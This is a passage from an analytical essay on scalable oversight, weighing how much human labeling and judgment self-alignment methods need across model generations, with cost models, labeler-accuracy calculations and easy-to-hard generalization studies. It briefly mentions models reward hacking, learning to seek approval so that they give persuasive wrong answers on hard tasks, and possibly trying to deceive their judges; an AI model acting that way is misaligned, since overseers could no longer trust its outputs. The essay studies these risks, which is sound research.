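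The same labels can arrive through web text, which now contains a lot of chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that one can't rule out such text in the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. It compares an older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the air. Dromedary-2's training data probably contains little chatbot output, since its prompt gives the cutoff as September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. A team repeating the experiment on a base model from 2026 couldn't be nearly as confident of this.

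A proprietary model used as a judge has a less direct influence. GPT-4 took no part in training Dromedary-2, but it graded the answers on the main benchmarks. If researchers keep the versions that score well, their choice of methods depends partly on GPT-4's grading, and through it on the preferences of OpenAI's labelers.

This kind of dependence can recur even when no individual team pays for labels. An assistant that imitates a stronger model gains less as it catches up, and its developers then need a stronger teacher. Someone has to align that teacher, and if there is no stronger model for it to imitate, people are one obvious source of judgment.

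### Two ways to read the small count

The SALMON paper, by Sun and colleagues, faults Constitutional AI and similar methods for inheriting a "heavy dependency" on human preferences, because those methods begin with an assistant already trained by RLHF. Bai and colleagues did start Constitutional AI with an assistant trained on human judgments of helpfulness. But critics of the small count can make the same objection to SALMON, because it also started with human judgments, including some that Anthropic had collected, though it used them in the reward model instead of the assistant. On this reading, "zero preference annotations" describes who collected the labels and when, and doesn't show that the method could have worked without them. If stronger models need comparisons between stronger answers, someone will have to collect more labels.

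Defenders can reply that Meta had access to public preferences too. It trained its reward models for LLaMA-2-Chat on Anthropic's harmlessness data and other open collections, and also gathered more than 1.4 million new preferences. Sun and colleagues gathered no new preferences and got a comparable assistant, so comparing the number of new labels is fair. It would be odd to count the work of making a reusable dataset again for every model trained on it. Anthropic released part of its data hoping that sharing would become standard practice.

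Their stronger argument comes from Dromedary-2 itself. The version before reinforcement learning never used the reward model, so it didn't depend on the 320,000 preferences, and it already matched LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench. Reinforcement learning then put it ahead, and on TruthfulQA raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 0.75 to 0.84. A team without the borrowed preferences could have skipped that stage and kept an assistant that GPT-4 rated about as highly as LLaMA-2-Chat.

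So the defenders have the better case on general helpfulness, at least as measured with GPT-4, but the critics do on judging harm, where the assistant's direct judgments were poor and the results depended mostly on the borrowed preferences.

### Taking the inherited input away

The obvious test is to retrain the reward model without the borrowed preferences and evaluate the resulting assistant. Sun and colleagues don't report such a test, but later work has run similar ones on other systems.

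*RLTHF* (2025) describes a method in which a GPT model labels preference data and people correct a small, selected part of it. In each round of the standard setup, people labeled a batch equal to 1 percent of the full dataset. When the researchers removed the human labels and let the system improve on its own, it struggled to exceed the accuracy of GPT's original labels, which they found too low to align a model well with human preferences. Human corrections also brought only slight improvement without extra weighting and the removal of suspect labels.

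*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar benefit from human work. The study started with a trained reward model and compared ways for people to improve its data. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points when annotators had notes on each task and what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and leading language models. The most useful human labels were therefore partly the work of AI, which makes the human input even harder to count.

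Both results suggest that fresh human judgment still adds something, though perhaps not much. Lambert describes the wider evidence as mixed. In academic studies, AI-generated preferences perform about as well as human ones, yet leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Even AI-generated labels depend on some human judgment, because the GPT models that supply them learned from people.

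Training a base model only on text from before chatbots existed removes more of this uncounted input. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter base model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, then taught it to converse with examples from sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it further using Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgments of its answers. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but Claude also gave those ratings. They acknowledge that training with Claude gave the model modern habits, and an earlier version wrote in listicles afterward.

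In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) kept modern influence lower. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was first trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books. They then trained it on about 1,000 examples whose answers could use only words from a passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the matching questions, another language model helped select the answers, and people reviewed the results.

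GPT-4o-mini judged this assistant on 376 prompts against GPT-1900, a model of similar vintage that had learned from unrestricted answers by modern AI. The assistant won 46.5 percent of the time, which is close to even, although TypewriterLM is more than twice as large. On a separate test of following instructions, the assistant did significantly worse than Talkie on all four measures. A second version, trained on 287,860 examples with questions that TypewriterLM had generated, did not differ significantly from Talkie on three of the four.

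The small set of examples also helped TypewriterLM answer questions about historical events before its cutoff. The share of answers with correct information rose from 6.1 percent for the base model to 20.5 percent. This fits the idea that light training mostly elicits what is already in the model.

These experiments make it unlikely that a base model must have read chatbot transcripts before a small amount of training can turn it into a rough assistant. They provide less evidence about alignment, because neither team measured whether its assistant was honest or harmless by the standards in Dromedary's principles. The effect of a principle that an assistant should be ethical depends on what the base model has learned "ethical" to mean, and a model whose training text ends in 1913 would have learned that mostly from nineteenth-century books. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may produce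 content that modern readers find offensive.

A better test would give Talkie and a similar model trained on modern text the same principles and worked examples, let each judge its own answers, and have people grade the two assistants. Talkie's developers have already trained such a model, a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing power, on recent web text. It beat Talkie on standard benchmarks, even after they removed questions that require knowledge from after 1930. So far they have compared the twins' knowledge and skills. Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use their older models as judges, which would take Claude out of the process.

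## Total input, marginal input and the rate of growth

Premise 2 depends on how much of the uncounted human work people must repeat for each stronger model, so testing it means comparing that work from one model to the next.

### What grows and what cancels out

Suppose a developer wants every new assistant to meet the same standard, for example that experts find a serious fault in at most one answer in a thousand. Let $d$ be the difficulty of the tasks the assistant has to handle and $c$ the capability of the model. The human work required is then

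$$H(d,c) = F + R(c) + L(d,c)$$

with every term in the same unit, such as hours. $F$ is one-off input, which later models can reuse. A principle that works equally well for the next model belongs here. $R(c)$ is recurring input, which people have to supply again for each model whatever its tasks, such as reading its answers for signs of reward hacking. $L(d,c)$ stands for the labels on the tasks themselves.

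For the first model, total human input is the whole of $H$. Each later model adds only its own $R$ and $L$, which make up its marginal human input, because $F$ already exists. The growth of required input is the change in $H$ as tasks get harder and models more capable, and $F$ drops out of it:

$$H(d',c') - H(d,c) = \big[R(c') - R(c)\big] + \big[L(d',c') - L(d,c)\big]$$

The web contains many lifetimes of writing, but if every later model can learn from the same text, that writing adds nothing to growth.

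In these terms, premise 2 is the claim that the uncounted work belongs to $F$. The argument for scalable oversight could rely on a weaker premise, under which some of that work may recur as long as it doesn't grow in step with capability. A company that needs 50 people to look for reward hacking in each new model can continue for decades, but not if it needs 50 people for one model, 500 for the next and 5,000 for the one after.

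Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Reverse Supervision at Scale* that the recurring part can't fall to zero. He imagines a developer with a few trusted labels and many unlabeled examples, who tries every possible way of labeling the rest and keeps whichever works best on the trusted few. Ten yes-or-no examples allow 1,024 labelings, and each further example doubles the number, so the search soon becomes too large for even a vastly faster computer. Makrehchi concludes that people must supply some guidance at the start and again whenever the tasks shift. That seems right, but his calculation assumes a learner with no useful prior knowledge. A base model has a great deal of it, so we can't use the calculation to estimate how much guidance such a model needs.

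The self-alignment papers report part of $H$ for one model at a time. The 37 lines written for Dromedary-2 omit most of $H$, so they don't establish its total, and one model can't show how $H$ changes as models get stronger. Between Dromedary and Dromedary-2, even the direction of the change depends on which items are counted. The human text fell from 216 items to 37, although the second base model was stronger. But 195 of the 216 items were seed prompts, which Sun and colleagues later replaced with borrowed questions and stopped counting. If we count only principles and worked examples, the human text rose from 21 items to 37. The second assistant also went through reinforcement learning, which the first did not.

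### Two methods over ten generations

An invented example shows how a single count can mislead. Method A takes 1,000,000 units of human work up front, plus 300 units for each generation of models, including the first. Method B takes 1,000 units for the first generation, and the amount doubles with each later generation. The table gives the cumulative human work for each method.

| Generation | Method A | Method B |
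|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,300 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,001,500 | 31,000 |
| 9 | 1,002,700 | 511,000 |
| 10 | 1,003,000 | 1,023,000 |
| 15 | 1,004,500 | 32,767,000 |

A reviewer who compares totals in the first generation will find that B uses a thousandth of the input A does. B's cumulative total stays lower through the ninth generation and passes A's in the tenth, when B uses 512,000 units to A's 300.

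Suppose other people had supplied A's million units years ago, as Meta and the writers of the web did for Dromedary-2. A paper on A would report 300 new labels and a paper on B would report 1,000. Both would look like alignment with minimal supervision, and readers couldn't tell from either count that the human input B needs doubles.

How fast human input grows matters as much as whether it grows. If B's input rose by 10 percent per generation instead of doubling, its cumulative input wouldn't pass A's until the 49th generation. At one generation a year, a developer could reasonably ignore the difference. Critics of self-alignment who show that some human work recurs, and defenders who cite a small number from one model, therefore both still need to show how fast the input grows from one generation to the next.

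### When a large total matters

A large initial input is a serious problem if it has to be repeated, as with the preference labels that RLHF teams had to refresh every week. If A's million units had to be replaced every third generation, A would have used about four million units by the tenth. B would still overtake it, but only in the twelfth generation. Replacing a fixed stock of labels takes a lot of human input, but it is much less dangerous over time than a requirement that keeps doubling.

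Even a cost that developers pay only once can shut people out. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used trained annotators, working with AI, to describe videos. Training them was the project's largest single expense and the main reason its first release was limited to about 4,000 videos, yet a count of finished labels would miss it. A large company could spread that expense over many projects, while a university group may have to give up. If only a few companies can afford $F$, outsiders will also find it hard to repeat the work and check whether a method does what its developers report.

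Reuse can also spread mistakes. Every reward model trained on SALMON's 320,000 borrowed preferences may inherit any biases of the people who provided them. These biases may go unnoticed, because developers can reuse an old dataset without reviewing it again. If they do recheck it for each new model, that work counts toward $R$.

### Growth in volume, difficulty and capability

AI systems now produce more work than they did in 2022, take on harder tasks, and are more capable. These changes happened at the same time, but they affect the human work required in different ways.

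The formula for $H$ covers getting an assistant to meet a standard and doesn't include the volume of work the assistant then does. That volume matters when people also have to oversee the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers can widen this gap by producing more code and experiments for people to review. At ten minutes each, 1,000 changes to a program take 167 hours to check, and 10,000 take ten times as long.

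Whether people must check more outputs as volume grows depends on why they are checking. To estimate an error rate of around 5 percent to within one percentage point, they need to check about 1,800 randomly chosen outputs, whether the system has produced a hundred thousand or a hundred million. But if one output in a million would be a disaster, a sample of 1,800 will miss it 99.8 percent of the time. Chan and colleagues list higher stakes as another reason that AI research may need more oversight, and high stakes make sampling inadequate.

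Harder judgments cost more. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, paid about 8 cents for each human label on a comment. Recruiters now offer attorneys 400 dollars an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). An hour of that work costs as much as 4,800 of the TikTok labels. If a developer replaced 100,000 such labels with 1,000 one-hour legal reviews, the number of labels would fall by 99 percent, but their total cost would rise almost fiftyfold. $H$ therefore needs a unit such as hours or money, because "a few hundred labels" means little without knowing how much time or money each one took.

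Greater capability can reduce the human work, at least on a task of fixed difficulty. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained three models to judge answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably draw out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, while 256 were enough to draw out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent accuracy with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepted.

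Mallen and Belrose treat this as weak evidence, partly because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini as an assistant. Its ten labels were in addition to many earlier ones, whose number is not known outside the company. The comparison between the two Llama models is cleaner because both were base models. It suggests that $L$ falls as $c$ rises with $d$ held constant. One would expect this if the labels mostly elicit knowledge and the larger model has more of it.

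In practice $d$ doesn't stay constant, because people give better models harder work. Suppose a new model needs half as many labels as its predecessor at any given difficulty, but its users bring it tasks that require three times as many labels as the old ones. The developer then needs 50 percent more labels than before. If the new tasks required only one and a half times as many, the developer would need 25 percent fewer. Findings that larger models learn from fewer labels usually come from a fixed test, so they don't show whether developers will need more or fewer labels overall.

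The recurring term could also rise or fall as systems become more capable. Chan and colleagues note that more capable systems may make fewer errors, leaving people less to find, but that the errors of automated researchers may be harder to notice. For reward hacking, harder-to-notice errors seem more worrying, since a better model might exploit its reward in ways that take days to find.

### Where more labelers stop helping

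Paying for more labels may not be enough for robust alignment. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a short online post, predicts that all the available human labor would be too little, even on simpler tasks that people can judge. This differs from what the post describes as the field's default view, which includes the ideas that "in the limit we just pay everyone to provide feedback" and that in practice a few thousand examples or a constitution seem good enough.

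That reply is about the quantity of labels, and an optimist with enough money could dispute it. The reply about labelers' competence is harder to answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each labeler, judging independently, is right 60 percent of the time. A majority of 101 labelers will then be right about 98 percent of the time. But if each labeler is right 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time, and hiring a thousand more labelers would make the majority almost certain to be wrong.

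Costs explode before they reach that point. For a majority to be right about 98 percent of the time, the number of labelers $n$ must be roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1}{(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

where $p$ is each labeler's chance of being right. At 60 percent this gives 100 labelers, at 55 percent 400, at 51 percent 10,000, and at 50.1 percent a million. At exactly 50 percent, no number is enough. So as tasks get harder and $p$ slides toward one half, a developer would see a problem of cost turn into a problem of competence. A growth rate measured on easy tasks could look gentle and give no warning of this.

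People can do worse than chance because a model that has learned from human approval tends to produce the kinds of wrong answer that people like. If labelers are comparing a correct but awkward proof with a polished one that contains a hidden mistake, they may be right less than 40 percent of the time. A developer who knew that the labelers were doing worse than chance could reverse their verdicts and be right 98 percent of the time. But to know this, the developer would need similar questions with reliable answers, which are hard to get for work beyond human judgment.

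The calculation also favors large groups, because it assumes that labelers make mistakes independently. If everyone instead got the same 60 percent of questions right and the same 40 percent wrong, a majority vote of 101 people, or of a million, would be no more accurate than one person. Real labelers presumably fall between these extremes, and a persuasive model could push them toward making the same mistakes.

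The growth of required input is therefore defined only while people judge better than chance or can be helped to do so. Beyond that, $L(d,c)$ has no finite value for ordinary labeling. Help can move the limit. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, people working with an unreliable assistant did better than the people or the assistant did alone. But a little help may not be enough. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models oversight as a game in which each player's skill rises with its general intelligence, except on two plateaus. On the lower plateau, where a player is incompetent at the task, becoming slightly more intelligent doesn't improve its play.

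Needing fewer labels can help with competence as well as cost. Shlegeris points out that if larger models learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each. A million dollars would pay about 70 cents for each of LLaMA-2-Chat's 1.4 million preferences, or 10,000 dollars for each of 100 judgments, which buys 25 hours of an attorney's time at the advertised rate. A lawyer who misses a flaw in a contract on a first reading might well find it in 25 hours.

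This seems to me the best argument that self-alignment bears on oversight beyond easy tasks, though it has limits. Mallen and Belrose found that expensive labels were a better use of money only when the budget covered enough of them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, and with good labels costing ten times as much as unreliable ones, buying only unreliable labels worked best at the smallest budgets. Labels can also arrive too late, which Shlegeris distinguishes from having too few. A developer who waits a month for each verdict can't update a reward model every week. If nobody can follow a proof, no amount of time will help people judge it.

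### What developers have bought

Nobody has measured $H$ across generations of leading models, so the available substitute is the number of labels developers bought. OpenAI used 33,207 human preferences for InstructGPT in 2022. A year later, Meta used 1,418,091 for LLaMA-2-Chat, about 43 times as many. Sun and colleagues list both figures but put question marks for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first Claude. For more recent models, spending is easier to track than the number of labels.

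Much of that spending goes through companies such as Mercor, which recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to supply human judgment to AI developers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

Mercor's chief executive said in July 2026 that revenue was running at two billion dollars a year, double the rate of four months earlier (Outlook Business, *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*). Contractors reportedly receive 60 to 70 percent of what customers pay. The same article separately reports that Mercor pays contractors more than four million dollars a day.

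Mercor's revenue was 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Chinese account, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91 percent came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on.

These figures are evidence against human input fading away soon. If leading developers needed only a few principles, they would have little reason to pay lawyers and doctors millions of dollars a day. But the figures can't show how $H$ grows. Spending rises when experts replace cheaper labelers, even if the hours stay the same, and one company's revenue rises when it takes customers from its rivals. Some of the money pays for testing models rather than training them, and much of the rest probably goes toward teaching them new professional skills rather than keeping their behavior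 at a fixed standard.

Developers may also buy more human input than they need. On MT-Bench, the GPT-4-graded test that Sun and colleagues used, Guanaco scored 6.4 after training on 9,846 demonstrations. OpenAssistant scored only 0.2 points higher, at 6.6, with 69,614 demonstrations and 39,670 preferences, though the models also differed in other ways, including size. A company competing to have the best model may pay a lot for a small gain, so its spending reflects how much it values that gain as well as what the standard requires.

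The number of labels needed also depends on how developers collect them. Developers usually gather all the human choices between answers from the starting model first, and then train on them. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, instead updated a 9-billion-parameter Google model after every 64 choices, and used an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to decide which pairs of answers to ask about next. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their model performed as well as one trained the usual way on 200,000. They project that a million choices collected their way would match a billion collected the usual way.

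If the projection holds, their method reduces both the number of labels needed and how fast that number grows as the standard rises. The two comparisons together imply that raising the standard enough to require a hundred times as many labels under the usual method would require only about eight times as many under theirs. A company that switched methods could buy far fewer labels even if its tasks stayed just as difficult.

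However, the choices in that experiment came from a simulated rater, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This made the experiment affordable, but the rater was also more capable than the model it judged, and its standards defined what counted as good. Its labels therefore couldn't become less reliable as the model improved, as people's labels might. The result is good evidence about how fast label costs must grow while the rater is competent, but no evidence about what happens once it no longer is.

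Purchases of human labels can also understate the need for them. If a model writes a proof that no mathematician can follow, its developer may buy no labels for it because nobody can supply useful ones. Spending could then level off either because models needed less guidance or because people could no longer give useful guidance, and the accounts would look the same in both cases.

To measure this directly, researchers would apply one method to several generations of base models and record the hours people spend until each assistant passes the same test. The test would need to get harder in known steps so that they could separate the effect of $d$ from that of $c$. The comparison by Mallen and Belrose follows part of this design, using one task and models of different sizes, and its result is encouraging for premise 2. But it used exam questions with known answers and counted only labels,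 not the other human work that goes into an assistant. Premise 2 depends mostly on $R(c)$, and SALMON's three added principles, which come from a single generation of models, are about the closest thing to a published measurement of that term.

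## Whether supervision on easy tasks carries over to hard ones

Premise 3 is that guidance on tasks people can judge carries over to tasks they can't. If it does, people can stop labeling where their judgment fails, and the labeling term in the formula for required input stops growing there. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody could grade the results. Researchers instead take tasks with known answers, withhold the answers to the harder ones during training, and then use those answers to grade the model. They call it easy-to-hard generalization when a model supervised only on easy tasks does well on hard ones.

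### Judges trained on easy problems

Zhiqing Sun, who had led the work on Dromedary, and colleagues ran such a test in mathematics in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024). They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They gave the models worked solutions and answers for the easy problems (levels 1 to 3), but only the questions for the hard ones (levels 4 and 5). They meant this to resemble mathematics itself, where many problems have been solved but some, such as the Millennium Prize Problems still open in 2024, have not.

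Earlier studies had found that models trained to solve easy problems often fail on hard ones. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained a reward model to judge solutions, and expected its skill to carry over better. One reason is that checking is often easier than solving. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes much longer than confirming that 89 times 97 equals 8,633.

The other reason is that a long solution consists of short steps, and a step in a hard problem may look much like a step in an easy one. The paper's main judge scores each line of a solution separately. In one hand-picked example, $y$ varies inversely as $\sqrt{x}$, with $y = 15$ when $x = 24$, and the task is to find $x$ when $y = 3$. The model correctly wrote $15 = k/\sqrt{24}$, but then divided by $\sqrt{24}$ instead of multiplying, and got 6.25 instead of 600. A judge needs only basic algebra to catch that error,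 however hard the rest of the problem is.

They used the judge in two ways. In the simpler one, the model writes many solutions to a problem and the judge helps choose among their final answers. The chosen answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} \; \prod_j s_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for its step $j$. If every score were 1, this would be an ordinary majority vote. Suppose three of five solutions end in 6.25 and the judge gives each a total weight of 0.1, while two end in 600 with a weight of 0.8 each. The majority picks 6.25, but the weighted vote picks 600 by 1.6 to 0.3.

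The judge's other use is in reinforcement learning, where its scores are part of the reward. Because the judge doesn't need an answer key, it can also score solutions to the hard problems.

### What the 34 percent consists of

In the main result, a 7-billion-parameter model supervised only on easy problems solved 34.0 percent of MATH500, a test of 500 problems from all five difficulty levels. The previous best result from reinforcement learning, with supervision on all levels, was 33.0 percent. The table shows results for several versions of the model on each part of the test. All versions but the last started from demonstrations on easy problems.

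| Training | Levels 1–3 (%) | Levels 4–5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations on easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Then PPO on easy questions, answer key only | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| Then DPO on easy questions, with the judge | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Then PPO on all questions, with the judge | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Then DPO on all questions, with the judge | 49.6 | 10.7 |
| Then PPO on all questions, answer key for all levels | 50.8 | 13.4 |
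| Demonstrations on all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 |

PPO and DPO are training algorithms. PPO rewards solutions as the model writes them, while DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse solutions.

The percentages imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 128 easy problems, up from 105, and 42 hard ones, up from 39. So 23 of the 26 additional correct answers were on easy problems, the levels where the model had supervision, and a gain of three problems out of 262 could easily be chance.

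Two runs reached 34.0 percent, with identical scores on both parts of the test. One of them used DPO and trained only on easy questions, so it reached that score without the judge scoring any hard solutions. When Sun and colleagues extended DPO to the hard questions, the model solved 28 hard problems, 11 fewer than before any reinforcement learning. PPO did better with the hard questions included, but it solved only two more hard problems than the version with no judge and no hard questions.

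The results were a little more encouraging in a second set of runs, which used step-by-step labels from people. PPO with the judge raised the number of hard problems solved from 32 to 39 and easy ones from 67 to 108.

Supervision on hard problems didn't help with them either. The model given demonstrations from all levels got 13.7 percent of the hard problems right, slightly fewer than the model given only easy demonstrations. Easy supervision did as well as hard supervision here mainly because neither achieved much, and most of these problems were probably beyond a 7-billion-parameter model of that kind whatever labels it had.

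The experiment also used more help than its description suggests. Sun and colleagues decided when to stop each reinforcement learning run by checking its accuracy on another 500 problems from all five levels, so the answers to some hard problems influenced the result. A developer working beyond human judgment wouldn't have those answers. The "human" demonstrations came from ChatGPT and a base version of GPT-4, and an automatic procedure labeled the steps for the runs in the table.

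### Choosing among answers

The judge helped more on hard problems when it only had to choose among solutions. Weighted voting beat majority voting throughout, and by a wider margin on the hard levels. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5 percent on MATH500 with 1,024 solutions per problem, while majority voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0 percent. A 7-billion-parameter judge could also improve the larger model's choices, which matters for oversight because the supervisor will often be weaker than the model it oversees.

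Sun and colleagues concluded that judges carry over to hard tasks better than solvers do. The judge's wider margin over majority voting on hard problems is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the majority is usually right on easy problems, which leaves the judge few mistakes to correct. A judge could therefore be somewhat worse on hard problems and still help more there.

Their coding experiment gives a fairer comparison. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model and a judge of the same size on introductory programming problems. The model then wrote 16 programs for each test problem, and the judge picked one. On new introductory problems, a single program passed all tests about 19 percent of the time, the judge's pick passed 30 percent of the time, and at least one of the 16 passed for 44 percent of problems. The judge closed about 44 percent of the gap between a random pick and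 a perfect one. On harder, interview-level problems, these figures were 5.3, 10.7 and 18.3 percent, so the judge closed about 42 percent of the gap.

That is better evidence for premise 3 than the headline result, because the judge did almost as well on problems one level harder. On competition problems, the hardest level, it picked a correct program for only 3 problems out of 100, too few to tell how well it judged. For more than four fifths of the interview-level problems, none of the 16 programs was correct, so no judge could have picked a correct one.

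Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found strong transfer even in solvers. On four sets of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, easy examples improved Llama-2-70B's performance on hard questions 70 to 100 percent as much as hard examples did. Since as few as ten easy examples were enough, they think the examples elicit knowledge the model already has. But transfer was weaker when the gap in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, the figure was 74 percent with eighth-grade examples and 57 percent with third-grade ones.

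### Difficulty measured on models

Both studies mostly judged difficulty by human standards, such as competition level or school grade. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured difficulty by which questions language models get wrong, and found much less transfer.

They took six sets of questions and collected the results of between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each set from a public leaderboard. They then applied a standard method from educational testing, the Rasch model, which assigns each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$ so that

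$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

fits the results as well as possible. This is the same curve that RLHF uses to predict which of two answers a person prefers. Here a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. The ranking barely changed when they used only a quarter of the models.

Kordi and colleagues divided each set into ten equal bins by difficulty and trained seven assistants of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time. They then tested each assistant on the other nine bins and compared its accuracy with its score before this training. The benefit shrank as the difficulty of the test bin moved further from that of the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, an assistant trained on the easiest tenth did well on the next few bins but got markedly worse from the middle of the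 range upward. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, assistants trained on the hardest bins did worse on easy questions than they had before.

Part of the disagreement with the earlier studies comes from how difficulty was measured. The ranking from model results correlated only weakly with most human measures. Its strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on MATH, while its correlation with the number of reasoning steps on the same problems was −0.08. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving ranked in the hardest tenth, and two models with 70 billion parameters or more got it wrong. A college-level question about an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group between molecules ranked in the easiest tenth. If "easy" training sets chosen by school grade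 contain many questions that are hard for models, some of the apparent transfer from easy to hard may be transfer between questions of similar difficulty.

The studies also used different comparisons. Hase and colleagues measured the benefit of easy examples as a share of the benefit of hard ones. Kordi and colleagues tested whether easy examples improved an assistant at all, and their assistants had already been through extensive training. If examples mostly elicit knowledge, an assistant that already uses its knowledge well has little to gain from any of them. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on one difficulty bin hardly ever improved results on another. On MATH, training on the published solutions made every assistant worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions that models had written. Some of the "limited transfer" may therefore have occurred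 because this kind of training helped little at any difficulty.

These results also don't directly contradict Sun and colleagues. Kordi and colleagues trained models to solve problems, not to judge solutions, and their MATH problems all came from level 5, so they never tested the jump from levels 1–3 to levels 4–5. Still, their finer scale shows how quickly transfer falls off as the gap in difficulty grows, which a simple division into easy and hard hides.

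Reinforcement learning seems to show a similar pattern. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on one difficulty level at a time, using levels assigned by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, presents the results as evidence that training on easy problems does not carry over to harder ones. That is right for a 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 50.0 percent of new level 5 problems both before and after training on level 1. But training on level 5 itself only raised the figure to 52.5 percent.

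But their 3-billion-parameter model did better than that description suggests. It solved 22.5 percent of new level 5 problems before training, 32.5 percent after training on level 1, 45.0 percent after level 3 and 47.5 percent after level 5. Training on level 3 thus gave 90 percent of the gain from training on level 5, and training on level 1 gave 40 percent. These figures are rough because the scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only 40 problems per level, and because Chen and colleagues used the same test to choose the best version of each model.

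Together, the studies suggest that supervision often carries over to somewhat harder tasks but weakens as the gap in difficulty grows. That would reduce the number of labels developers need, but the number would keep growing. If supervision carries over only to tasks a level or two harder, people have to keep labeling tasks just below the hardest ones their models attempt, and eventually they would be unable to label those tasks too.

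### What "hard" can mean

The ball question was hard for models and trivial for people, while the enzyme question was the reverse. A level 5 competition problem is hard for most people to solve, but anyone with the answer key can grade the final answer. Premise 3 concerns tasks that people cannot judge even with time and help, such as the unreadable proof or a plan whose flaws no expert would notice.

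None of these experiments includes a task beyond human judgment, because each needed correct answers to measure the result. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this and give unsolved scientific questions as an example of where their findings may not hold. The experiments do show that a problem can be harder to solve without becoming much harder for a trained model to judge. A developer would need a further reason to think this holds where people have no answer key.

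Supervision on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones, because the correct answer on an easy task is nearly always the one people would approve. A model trained on easy labels could therefore be learning to produce either. On hard tasks the two diverge, and a model that had learned to seek approval would give persuasive but wrong answers. In the experiments on MATH, such errors would have lowered the score, because the answer key was right at every difficulty level. On tasks beyond human judgment, they might go unnoticed. Stress tests by Canavan and colleagues, covered in "Getting a model's own judgment without labels", bear on which of the two a model learns.

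### Mathematics with a proof checker

In mathematics, people can sometimes avoid the problem by using a program to check the work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and it was still open when Sun and colleagues used those problems as an example.

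The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and is too long for anyone to read in full. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small piece of code called the kernel checks the proof by applying basic logical rules and looking for gaps. Unlike the AI that helped find the proof, the kernel follows fixed rules and makes no statistical guesses.

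The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes checks with several independent programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked from an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. That precaution would make sense for any work by an AI that might try to deceive its judge.

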